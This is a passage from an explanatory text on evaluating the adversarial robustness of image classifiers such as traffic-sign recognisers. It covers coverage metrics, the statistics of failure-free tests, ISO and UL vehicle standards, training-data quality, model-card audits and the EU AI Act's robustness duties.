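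The method also assumes that one photograph can represent all others with the same combination of values. *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (2021) treats this as a belief that developers should revise when a test contradicts it. For example, if a developer put all angles from 0 to 15 degrees in one category, that category would be too broad, because the stickers fooled GTSRB-CNN from straight ahead but not from 15 degrees at the same distance. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) lets the developer require several examples of a combination instead of one, which helps when failures within it are fairly common.

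A coverage figure accounts only for the factors that someone listed. The developers of the DARPA sensor could have tested it in every combination of distance, light and weather, and it could still have missed the Marine who somersaulted past it.

### Neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software often measure how much of the code their tests run. This measure is almost useless for a neural network, because the network runs the same code for nearly every picture. The numbers that its neurons pass on vary from picture to picture.

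*DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output passes a threshold in at least one test / all neurons

If 640 of a network's 1,000 neurons pass the activation threshold in at least one test, neuron coverage is 64 per cent. The DeepXplore tool uses gradients to find pictures that activate more neurons and that several models trained for the same task classify differently. When two models classify a picture differently, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to label the new pictures. These pictures reached 34.4 per cent higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs, and retraining on them improved accuracy by up to 3 per cent.

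Many researchers hoped that a network tested with high coverage, and retrained on the failures, would also be more robust. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, checked this on 100 models trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. They measured robustness partly by the CLEVER score, an estimate of how large a perturbation must be to change a model's answer. The score's correlation with neuron coverage was between −0.16 and −0.29, so for two models picked at random, the one with higher neuron coverage had the lower robustness score roughly 60 per cent of the time.

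That result is weaker evidence against coverage measures than it looks, because Dong and colleagues ran the same test pictures through every model. They were therefore comparing models, not better and worse sets of tests. Their second comparison is closer to what testers do. They added adversarial examples to the training data, retrained the models, and found no positive correlation between gains in coverage and gains in robustness for any of the coverage measures. They suggest that one possible reason is that retraining can produce a very different network, whereas fixing a bug in ordinary software leaves most of the program unchanged.

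Generating tests to increase neuron coverage can make them worse. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that such tests revealed fewer defects, looked less natural and led the network to give a narrower range of answers. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that earlier tools succeeded in finding failures because they searched for adversarial examples, which are common throughout the space that coverage measures divide up.

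In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues compared coverage-driven tests with ordinary gradient attacks and found that the gradient attacks uncovered more failures. A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), confirmed this with a larger model and larger images. But in both studies, adversarial training with gradient attacks did not repair the failures that the coverage-driven tests had found. This is the best argument for running coverage-driven tests, though it is stronger evidence for the value of varied test images than for the coverage score.

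Defenders of neuron coverage replied that the early measures were too crude. Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, object that these measures discard most of the information in a neuron's output by applying a threshold, and ignore that neurons in a layer work together. Their measure, NLC, uses the variance of each neuron's output and how the outputs vary together. It did better than earlier measures in their experiments.

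Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, answer that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10. The variance is 100. If the tester adds two tests with outputs of +5 and −5, the variance drops to 62.5, so adding tests has lowered the coverage. Yuan and colleagues had proposed counting only tests that raise the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. Starting with +5 and −5 gives a final value of 62.5, while starting with +10 and −10 gives 100. In experiments on real networks, the order changed the result by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot express it as a percentage or use it to decide when to stop.

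The two groups also disagree about what coverage should measure. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a good measure should rank a set of adversarial examples above an ordinary test set. Kim and colleagues object that a set of only adversarial examples may reveal many failures while leaving most ordinary inputs untested. They seem to be right, and a set that covers ordinary inputs well may also contain no attacks. Neuron coverage may help a developer generate varied tests, but a user who reads that tests reached 98 per cent of a model's neurons learns almost nothing about how hard the model is to fool.

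### Coverage of attacks

For attacks, the space has at least three dimensions, and results carry over differently along each:

| Dimension | Examples | When a result carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Type of perturbation | Small pixel changes, stickers, colour shifts, bending, projected light | Rarely from one type to another |
| Size | 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 | From a larger limit to a smaller one |
| Attacker's knowledge | White-box, queries only, transfer only | From white-box to the others, if the white-box attack is strong |

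Five types, three sizes and three levels of knowledge make 45 combinations. Suppose a developer runs AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255. This tests one type at one size, with white-box attacks and one query-only attack, so it directly covers two combinations. If the attacks are strong, the result also gives a minimum accuracy for the smaller limit and for attackers who know less, which raises the total to six. The other 39 remain untested, including every combination that involves a sticker.

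The number of combinations tested also doesn't show how hard the tester tried. A photograph taken in fog tests the model in fog regardless of effort, but a weak attack shows little about how the model would handle a stronger one. Two testers can report the same coverage even if one ran a single step of FGSM and the other spent weeks adapting an attack to the defence. To tell these tests apart, a reader needs to know the number of steps, restarts and queries, and whether anyone designed an attack for that model.

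How well an attack works also depends on operating conditions. The fake stop signs, for example, worked much better in sunshine than at night. Crossing the 45 kinds of attack with the 1,440 conditions gives 64,800 combinations. Testing every pair is still feasible, and would at least test each kind of attack once in each kind of weather.

### What 3,000 tests without a failure prove

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 photographs at random from those a classifier will meet in use, and it gets them all right. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is

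(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

The probability that a classifier with failure rate p makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent trials is (1 − p)^3000, which equals 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent. A classifier that failed more often would make at least one mistake in more than 95 per cent of such tests, so a tester who sees no mistakes can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this limit. A single failure in the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent.

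The limit applies only to the overall failure rate on inputs drawn in the same way as the test photographs. If 30 of the photographs show snow, the tests show only that the failure rate in snow is below about 9.5 per cent. The tests must also be independent. If the 3,000 photographs are video frames from 30 drives, and frames from the same drive tend to succeed or fail together, they provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests, and the limit for the whole set is again close to 9.5 per cent.

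The 30 photographs that cover every pair of conditions give no such limit, because the developer chose them instead of drawing them at random. A developer needs both chosen photographs, to find rare combinations that cause failures, and a random sample, to show how often failures happen in ordinary use.

Neither gives a limit on attacks, because an attacker looks for the inputs that fail, however rare they are. The network that Gilmer and colleagues trained on points from two spheres made no mistakes on 20 million random points, which puts its failure rate on such points below 0.000015 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Their attack still found errors close to typical points.

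If the tester attacks 3,000 randomly chosen pictures and every attack fails, the calculation does apply to that attack, which would succeed on fewer than 0.1 per cent of similar pictures. The calculation gives no limit for an attacker who uses a different method or searches for longer.

### Road-vehicle safety standards

The international standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) addresses hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken. It covers systems from driver assistance to full automation. One of its examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway.

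Under the standard, developers evaluate both known hazardous scenarios and the risk from unknown ones. Its examples of suitable measures include simulation, long-term driving and tests with "a high coverage of relevant scenarios". Its bibliography lists NIST's work on combinatorial testing. Developers also set a validation target, such as a certain number of hours without hazardous behaviour. The arithmetic is the same as for the photographs. To show with 95 per cent confidence that hazardous behaviour occurs less than once in a million hours, a developer needs about three million hours without any.

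ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and ISO assigns attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. A faded sign or ordinary graffiti belongs in ISO 21448 testing as part of the car's surroundings, but the same marks would apparently fall outside it if someone had computed them to fool the car. A manufacturer could easily leave such attacks untested if its safety engineers regard stickers as a security problem and its security engineers concentrate on networks and software.

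*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends the older standards to AI components and includes guidance on test methods, datasets, and physical and virtual testing. But ISO says that uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for it to set detailed requirements for the process or product. Developers instead write an assurance argument for each project, explaining why the evidence shows that the risk is acceptably low, and re-evaluate it while the system is in use. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026.

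UL 4600, a US standard, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it does not apply to the driver-assistance systems in the cars that McAfee and Wang's team tested. It requires a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. The developer and an independent assessor both check conformity with the standard. UL sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, and it requires developers to address security but does not specify how.

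A buyer who reads that a car conforms to one of these standards therefore still doesn't know which attacks anyone tried on it, and would have to check the test results.

### Signs of a trustworthy test report

A good test report gives a reader enough detail to work out what the testers left out. In particular:

- It identifies the exact version of the model and says whether the tests covered the model alone or the whole system, including the detector, tracking and memory.
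- It lists the conditions and their values, explains who chose them and why, and names the combinations that nobody tested.
- It gives the number of tests and failures for each important condition. An average of 99 per cent may hide 60 per cent in snow.
- It explains whether the testers drew the inputs at random or selected them, and counts separate drives or objects as well as frames.
- It includes unaltered inputs under the same conditions, and random changes of the same size and position as the attack. Without these, a reader cannot tell how many errors the attack caused.
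- It states the type and size of each perturbation, what the attacker knew, how long the attack ran, and whether someone adapted it to the model's defences.
- It shows results for increasingly large perturbations, up to the point where the model fails. If no attack ever succeeded, even when the attacker could change the whole picture, the attack was probably broken.

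## How data quality affects robustness

A buyer who cannot get a good test report may still learn something about a model's training data, such as how many pictures the developers used and who labelled them. Data quality covers several separate properties. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) lists accuracy, consistency, completeness and representativeness, and links them to performance and robustness, but it tests robustness to noise and blur, not to attacks. A property that makes a model more accurate may do little to stop an attacker, so each property needs its own evidence.

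### The number of examples

A robust classifier can need far more examples than an accurate one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for an artificial case with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example x is a list of d numbers:

x = y · θ + σ · noise

Here θ is a fixed list of averages, each about 1 in size, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The learner has to estimate θ from labelled examples.

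Suppose each input has d = 10,000 numbers, the noise in each has standard deviation σ = 6, and the learner multiplies a single example by its label to get the weights of a linear classifier. This classifier gets only about 0.3 per cent of new inputs wrong. If an attacker can change each number by up to 0.25, which is small compared with the noise, the error rate rises to about 72 per cent. Under the same attack, the error rate is about 10 per cent when the weights are averaged over three examples, and almost zero with ten.

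The weights from one example are mostly noise. The effects of this noise nearly cancel on an ordinary input but add up under attack, as with the pixel changes in the linear sign classifier. Averaging over more examples removes more of the noise.

In the general result, σ grows with d so that one example remains just enough for accuracy. The number of examples needed for robustness then grows roughly in proportion to ε²√d, where ε is the limit on how much the attacker can change an input. With far fewer examples, no learning algorithm can do much better under attack than always giving the same answer.

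Schmidt and colleagues also studied a case where every input value is +1 or −1. In that case, a classifier that first rounds each input needs no more examples for robustness than for accuracy, because rounding removes small perturbations. Handwritten digits are almost pure black and white, and adding a rounding step greatly reduced the number of training digits needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted its training pictures even under attack. It classified 87 per cent of new pictures correctly without an attack, but only 47 per cent under attack. We would expect this gap between training and new pictures under attack if the training set is too small.

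The benefit of more data looks much smaller in a comparison of existing models. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times more data was associated with a drop of 3.2 percentage points in attack success, but larger models also tend to be trained on more data. When the researchers separated the two effects, the drop was only 0.46 points for data and 12.5 for model size. The most robust model was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and models trained on about 155 times as many did slightly worse.

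This is weak evidence of robustness against a capable attacker. The tests used changes such as random colour shifts, geometric patterns and blur, and no attack used the models' gradients. The models also differed in design and training method, so the success of the selected images may have other causes.

### Wrong labels

A network that exactly fits a mislabeled training picture has to put a small region of the wrong class around that picture. An attacker can then alter similar pictures so that they fall inside that region. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues proved in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) that a few wrong labels can make nearly all inputs vulnerable in this way.

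Suppose the pictures fall into 1,000 equally common clusters, each containing one true class, and 1 per cent of the training labels are wrong at random. With 100,000 training pictures, about 63 per cent of the clusters contain at least one wrong label. With a million, there is about a 95 per cent chance that every cluster contains one. A classifier that fits all the labels then has an error within one cluster's width of every picture. More data therefore makes this problem worse if the share of wrong labels stays the same.

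Sanyal and colleagues trained a network on noisy copies of two handwritten digits, with some of the labels flipped. For some amounts of label noise, errors on ordinary test pictures stayed close to zero while errors under attack rose sharply. Most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training pictures in the network's internal representation. The network had learned the correct labels well before it memorized the wrong ones, and it was harder to fool at that earlier stage.

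Adversarial training prevents some of this memorizing. In an experiment that randomized 15 per cent of the MNIST training labels, an ordinary network learned every label, while an adversarially trained one failed to learn 997, of which 994 were random. But about 8,100 of the 60,000 training labels must have been wrong, so the adversarially trained network still learned most of the wrong ones. Adversarial training can also keep a network from learning correct labels on unusual pictures, such as a rare kind of cat, which lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures.

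Theoretical results since then depend on how the classifier is trained. In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) proved that ordinary linear models can fit noisy data and stay accurate, yet become easy to fool. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy data and remain nearly as robust as possible if the perturbations are moderate. Natural labelling mistakes did less harm than random ones in the experiments of *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022), so results from randomly flipped labels may exaggerate the danger.

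Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that correcting the labels does not make an ordinary network robust. More detailed labels also helped in their experiments. They trained one network on the 100 narrow classes of CIFAR-100, then grouped its answers into broad classes. This network was harder to fool than one trained only on the broad classes.

Label errors are common even in test sets. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that, on average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels in ten popular test sets are wrong. These errors affect the measurement rather than the model, because a correct answer counts as a mistake if the test label is wrong.

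An attack can also alter a picture so much that its label is no longer correct. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that fooled their best model. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified them, and by the team's criteria 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Without those pictures, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent. A larger and more independent group of people might exclude a different set of pictures, but some of the model's remaining failures are clearly due to faulty test pictures.

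### Uneven classes

The stop-sign sticker study used only 17 of the 47 classes in the LISA sign dataset because the number of examples per class was so uneven. Leaving out the rare signs avoids training on too few examples, but a car using the classifier would still encounter those signs on the road.

Rare classes are easier to fool as well as harder to recognise. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (2026) reports results on a deliberately uneven version of CIFAR-10. The figures for one of the better versions of its method allow a calculation of attack success:

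| Classes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.27% | 34.78% | 49% |
| Rare ones only | 62.01% | 25.04% | 60% |

If the attack had succeeded equally often in both rows, robust accuracy on the rare classes would be about 32 per cent. The classifier also tends to mistake rare classes for common ones, so a targeted attack may turn a rare warning sign into a common speed limit more easily than the reverse.

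*Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) gives a geometric explanation. In a simple two-class test, as the class imbalance grew, accuracy on the rare class fell both with and without an attack, and the adversarially trained model's decision boundary became more distorted. Adversarial training also increased the rare class's errors under attack in that test. On CIFAR-10 images with uneven class sizes, however, it made the model more robust overall.

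The number of images in each class does not explain every gap in robustness between classes. *TAET* (2025) shows a defence that did poorly on the three rarest classes but also on one of the more common ones. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found that adversarial training itself can create large differences between classes, and *GF-Score* (2026) cites earlier work in which robust accuracy varied by more than 30 percentage points from class to class. Some of these gaps may arise because some classes look more alike than others.

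Developers can reduce the gap in robustness between classes. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) describes adjusting the size of the training perturbations for each class, which particularly helped rare classes. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) reports that using richer labels during training improved robustness and made it more even across classes.

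An overall score can hide weak performance on one class. Suppose a model correctly classifies 80 per cent of 500 attacked stop signs and 20 per cent of 100 attacked yield signs. Its robust accuracy is 70 per cent, but the average of the two classes is only 50 per cent. *TAET* proposes reporting this class average, which it calls balanced robustness. A buyer still could not tell from that average which sign is the weak one.

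### Misleading cues

A model can learn the wrong features even from a dataset that is large, balanced and correctly labelled. Suppose most of the stop signs in the training pictures stand in front of trees and most of the speed-limit signs stand against open sky. The classifier may learn to tell the signs apart by their backgrounds. Test pictures from the same dataset follow the same pattern, so its accuracy will look good.

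An attacker can choose a stop sign that stands against the sky rather than in front of trees. That background already makes the classifier more likely to output "speed limit", so smaller stickers may be enough to cause the misclassification.

The Cylance bypass worked in much the same way, because the antivirus model associated strings from a video game with harmless programs. The hidden patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in CIFAR-10 are harder to remove, because they do predict the label and people cannot see them.

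Adding attacked pictures to the training data can introduce new cues. Zimmerli and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs, half of them overlaid with coloured geometric patterns. The classifiers were then robust to patterns with new shapes, sizes and angles, but not to patterns with new colours. They had probably learned to ignore the colours used in training rather than patterns in general.

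### Contrast and brightness

Even harmless changes to the appearance of the training pictures can affect robustness. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) made several versions of CIFAR-10 with stronger contrast, which moved pixel values towards 0 or 1. At one setting, a value of 0.6 became about 0.91 and 0.4 became about 0.09. People could still recognise the objects. The researchers trained new networks on each version and tested them on pictures changed in the same way.

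With ordinary training, clean accuracy barely changed up to that setting. With adversarial training, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.2 to 79.7 per cent, although clean accuracy fell from 85.4 to 80.0. Lowering the contrast instead reduced robust accuracy to 33.0 per cent. Making the pictures brighter or darker also changed robust accuracy considerably.

A collection can even be harder to classify but easier to defend. Ding and colleagues compared small pictures of clothing with versions that showed only the outlines:

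| Pictures | Ordinary training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Outlines only | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

The cause is still unclear. Stronger contrast leaves an attacker less room to change pixels that are already near 0 or 1, but letting the attacker exceed those limits made little difference. Stronger contrast also moves the classes further apart, but datasets with the same distance between classes gave different robust accuracies.

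A carmaker could not expect the same protection from turning up the contrast. Ding and colleagues attacked the pictures after changing the contrast, but a sticker changes the scene before the software processes it, and the processing may strengthen the perturbation. At the setting above, a change from 0.48 to 0.52 becomes a change from about 0.17 to 0.83.

The result matters most when someone compares figures from different sources. A training method that gives 70 per cent robust accuracy on one company's pictures may give a much lower figure on another's, even if both sets of pictures show the same signs and both companies use the same attack.

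### Synthetic pictures

If CIFAR-10 is too small for robust training, developers can generate more pictures. They train a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on the 50,000 real training pictures and use its output in adversarial training. The first four rows below come from *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026), and the last row is the best model of Bartoldson and colleagues. All results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack.

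| Synthetic pictures | Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 55.27% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.35% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 67.31% |
| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% |
| 300 million | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% |

The pictures do not account for the whole rise, because the networks also differ. The rows for 1 million and 20 million pictures use the same network, but it trained six times as long with 20 million. Doubling the training time with 1 million pictures added 0.6 points, so most of the four-point difference probably came from the extra pictures. On ImageNet, 4 million synthetic pictures raised robust accuracy at 4/255 by about three points for one network and five for another.

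Huang and colleagues improved robust accuracy slightly further by also training the classifier to match the generator's internal representation of each picture. With 50 million synthetic pictures, this raised a transformer's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.31 to 72.03 per cent.

These gains are consistent with the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues. A generator trained on the same real pictures counts as part of the learning algorithm, so it could not overcome the limit in their artificial case. On photographs, earlier methods had evidently not made full use of the real pictures.

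The quality of the synthetic pictures also matters. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks on pictures from better and worse generators and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants for a given generator. Lower-quality pictures raise both B and E, and adding more pictures does not reduce E. The researchers predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent even with perfect pictures, partly because the attack makes some test pictures unrecognisable.

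NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that agencies from eight countries issued in March 2026, advises developers to prefer real data or give it more weight, because generated data can introduce bias. The best CIFAR-10 model followed this advice, even though most of its training samples were synthetic. Bartoldson and colleagues used one real picture for every seven synthetic ones. Over 500 million training samples, they trained the network on each real picture about 1,250 times and on each synthetic one only once or twice.

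They also trained a model on synthetic pictures alone, and it reached 71.7 per cent. That stage therefore does not require real pictures, although the generator had learned from them. *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025) likewise found that, for ordinary accuracy, synthetic pictures could not match real ones on their own but helped when added to them.

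Synthetic images help when the real dataset represents the task well but is too small. The official advice matters more when the real dataset has gaps. A generator trained only on sunny streets cannot reliably learn what a snow-covered sign looks like, and one trained on 20 examples of a rare sign may repeat their backgrounds thousands of times. A developer can then report a huge training set that has the same faults as the original.

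### What a buyer can infer

If a class has few training examples, the buyer should ask for robust accuracy on that class. If all the training pictures come from one city or one camera, tests on pictures from other cities or cameras become more important. Unchecked labels are a greater concern if the developer trained the model until it fitted every one of them.

The buyer cannot quantify these doubts. Nobody can calculate from a 3 per cent label error rate, for example, how often stickers will fool the classifier. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) notes that people generally expect classifiers to become less trustworthy as inputs depart from the training data, but that little has been done to quantify either the departure or the loss of trust.

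Good data is even weaker evidence of resistance to attack. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of pictures in every class and fairly few label errors, yet a standard network trained on it classifies no pictures correctly under a white-box attack at 8/255. The robustness gains from synthetic pictures all come from networks with adversarial training, so a seller who advertises millions of extra pictures should also be able to say whether the developers used adversarial training, and with what kind of perturbation.

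## What a model card can tell a user

A model card is a short document, issued with a model, that describes the model's intended use, test results and limits. It is usually the first place a buyer can find out how the developers trained and tested the model. A good card can show that a task is outside the tested scope, but few cards contain enough information to show that a model will withstand an attack.

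### The sections of a card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers issue every released model with a record of one or two pages. They were mainly worried about models that work worse for some groups of people, such as face analysis software that makes more errors on darker-skinned women. They did not design the card with attackers in mind, but six of its nine sections help a user judge the risk of evasion:

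| Section | What the developers should report | Why it matters for evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Planned tasks and users, and uses that are out of scope | The user can check whether anyone designed the model for the task |
| Factors | Groups of people, cameras and surroundings that may affect results | An attacker can choose a condition that nobody tested |
| Evaluation data | The test sets, the reasons for choosing them, and any cropping or filtering | Careful cropping can make a model, or an attack on it, look better than it is in use |
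| Training data | As much detail as for the test data, or at least how the examples are distributed | Rare classes tend to be easier to fool |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors, with confidence intervals | An average can hide a weak class or condition |
| Caveats and recommendations | Known gaps and further tests needed | The user learns what to test first |

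The other three sections cover the model's version and type, the choice of metrics, and ethical considerations.

The section on factors is the most useful for finding gaps in testing. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to list the factors that could plausibly affect performance and those they tested, and to explain any difference. A developer who does this gives the user a list of untested conditions.

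None of the model card's nine sections is for attacks. Mitchell and colleagues mention "adversarial testing" only as a separate tool that could complement the card. But they let developers add to the card, and its existing format would suit attack results well. A developer could treat the attack as one more factor and report accuracy with no attack, with stickers and with small pixel changes, each in daylight and at night.

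The two sample cards in the proposal show that even a careful card can leave a lot untested. The card for a classifier that detects smiles in photographs lists camera, lens, lighting and humidity as factors that may matter, but gives results only for age and gender, because the public test set had no labels for the rest. The other card is for a model that scores how toxic an online comment is. Many people have a motive to get abusive comments past such a model, yet the card has no results for comments altered to evade it. It does rule out fully automated moderation, which limits the harm an evasion could do.

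The toxicity card also covers the first and fifth versions of the model. The first did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. A user should therefore check that a card's results are for the version being offered. Retraining can change both a model's accuracy and how easy it is to fool.

### Datasheets, system cards and bills of materials

Developers also issue other documents with similar names, and each answers different questions about a sign classifier:

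| Document | What it describes | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | One trained model | How accurate is the classifier in low light? |
| Datasheet | A dataset | Who labelled the photographs, and where did they come from? |
| System card | A whole system as users meet it | What does the car do when the classifier's answer changes from frame to frame? |
| AI bill of materials | The parts a model depends on, in a form that software can read | Which existing model did the developers start from? |

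*"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) explains that a datasheet covers how and why people collected and processed the data. For a car, the system card would be the most relevant of the four, since whether a misread sign matters can depend on memory and tracking. But many system cards are too general to act on, and others are incomplete or not public, according to *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025).

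The bill of materials extends a practice from ordinary software, where companies list every component so they can trace flaws. It contains no attack results, but it can help a tester choose an attack. If it shows that a sign classifier started from a well-known public model, an attacker would probably use that model as the surrogate, so the tester should too.

### What published cards contain

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as it stood in October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 had a card, or about 43 per cent, but these accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections the developers had filled in:

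| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

Even a completed evaluation section may lack the figures a user needs. Only 26.9 per cent of these sections contained sentences about results, or about 4 per cent of all cards. The true share of cards with results is probably higher, because the sorting was automatic and some developers put their results elsewhere on the card. The results that did appear were mostly averages over a whole test set.

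Testing a model properly against attacks is a bigger obstacle than writing its card. The test takes far longer, and nobody can fill in the card's section on attacks until someone has run it. A member of the team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes, and downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with similar models.

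Newer audits find more complete cards, at least for popular models. Mamirov and colleagues checked 100 Hugging Face cards and found evaluation metrics on more than 90 per cent, some kind of safety evaluation on about 65 per cent and out-of-scope uses on about 60 per cent. They counted even brief mentions, and the safety material was often superficial. Developers used 97 different headings for usage information, so a buyer comparing two cards may have trouble finding the same details on both.

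*AI Transparency Atlas* also proposes scoring documentation out of 100, with two points for adversarial robustness, the same as for the number of tokens (pieces of text) a model can handle. A developer could therefore score 98 without reporting any robustness results. This weighting may be reasonable for comparing chatbots in general, but anyone choosing a classifier for a security task would need to check the robustness item separately.

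Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded general-purpose models with publicly available parameters. By January 2026, 498 of them had a card and 376 had fields specifically about safety. The documentation of 288 contained words related to information security, but this was a keyword count, so a card stating that nobody had tested the model's security might well be included. The researchers also read the content and found that safety sections often consisted of general warnings, without describing a test method, observed failures or adversarial conditions under which safety gets worse.

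Within this group, downloads explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how much the documentation covered. This is consistent with the 2022 study, which compared the top 100 models with tens of thousands of obscure ones. Popular models have better cards than the average upload, but a buyer choosing among popular models can't assume that the most popular one has the best card.

These audits mostly concern models that handle text. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to generate a bill of materials for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models, including 1,082 image classifiers, from its public pages. Adding up the published groups shows that 84 per cent of the image classifiers' bills named a dataset, 20 per cent listed technical limitations and 4 per cent included a safety-risk assessment. A user of an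 image classifier is thus far more likely to learn what data it came from than where it fails.

The tool probably missed some information. It found no intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although many Hugging Face cards describe one. It also counted nearly every model as having a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. A buyer who only checks that a seller has filled in every field could accept a document with almost nothing in it.

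Estimates of how many models disclose their training data depend on which models are sampled. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier study of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which 14 per cent disclosed their training datasets. Erfan and colleagues found datasets listed for 39 per cent, but they left out models with 100 downloads or fewer.

### Official guidance and the EU AI Act

The eight-country supply-chain guidance from New Zealand's NCSC advises organisations to choose models with a bill of materials or similar document that lists data sources and known limitations. It also recommends testing a model before use and regularly afterwards, and keeping a register of approved versions. It suggests considering tools that imitate evasion attacks, but warns that their effectiveness can be hard to verify. Supplier contracts can include audit rights, which would help a buyer who wants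 to see the original test results.

For evasion attacks, the guidance suggests asking how the developer designs a model "to be resilient to unusual inputs". A seller could answer this honestly with results for fog and blur and leave out attacks. A better question would be which attacks the developer tried on this version of the model and how often they succeeded. Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures, so buyers should not count on it to improve a model's overall performance, although the guidance mentions that it can.

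The EU AI Act goes further by imposing legal duties on the providers of systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against adversarial examples. Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity the provider has tested, and any known circumstances that could affect it. Instructions that met these duties would contain much of what most model cards omit.

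The Act does not set a minimum robust accuracy or name an attack that providers must run. Under Article 15, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*), but the technical standards for high-risk systems are late. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity provisions and hope their analysis will inform those standards. Until the standards exist, one provider could declare a robustness figure from tests with small pixel changes and another a figure from tests with stickers, and users could not compare the two.

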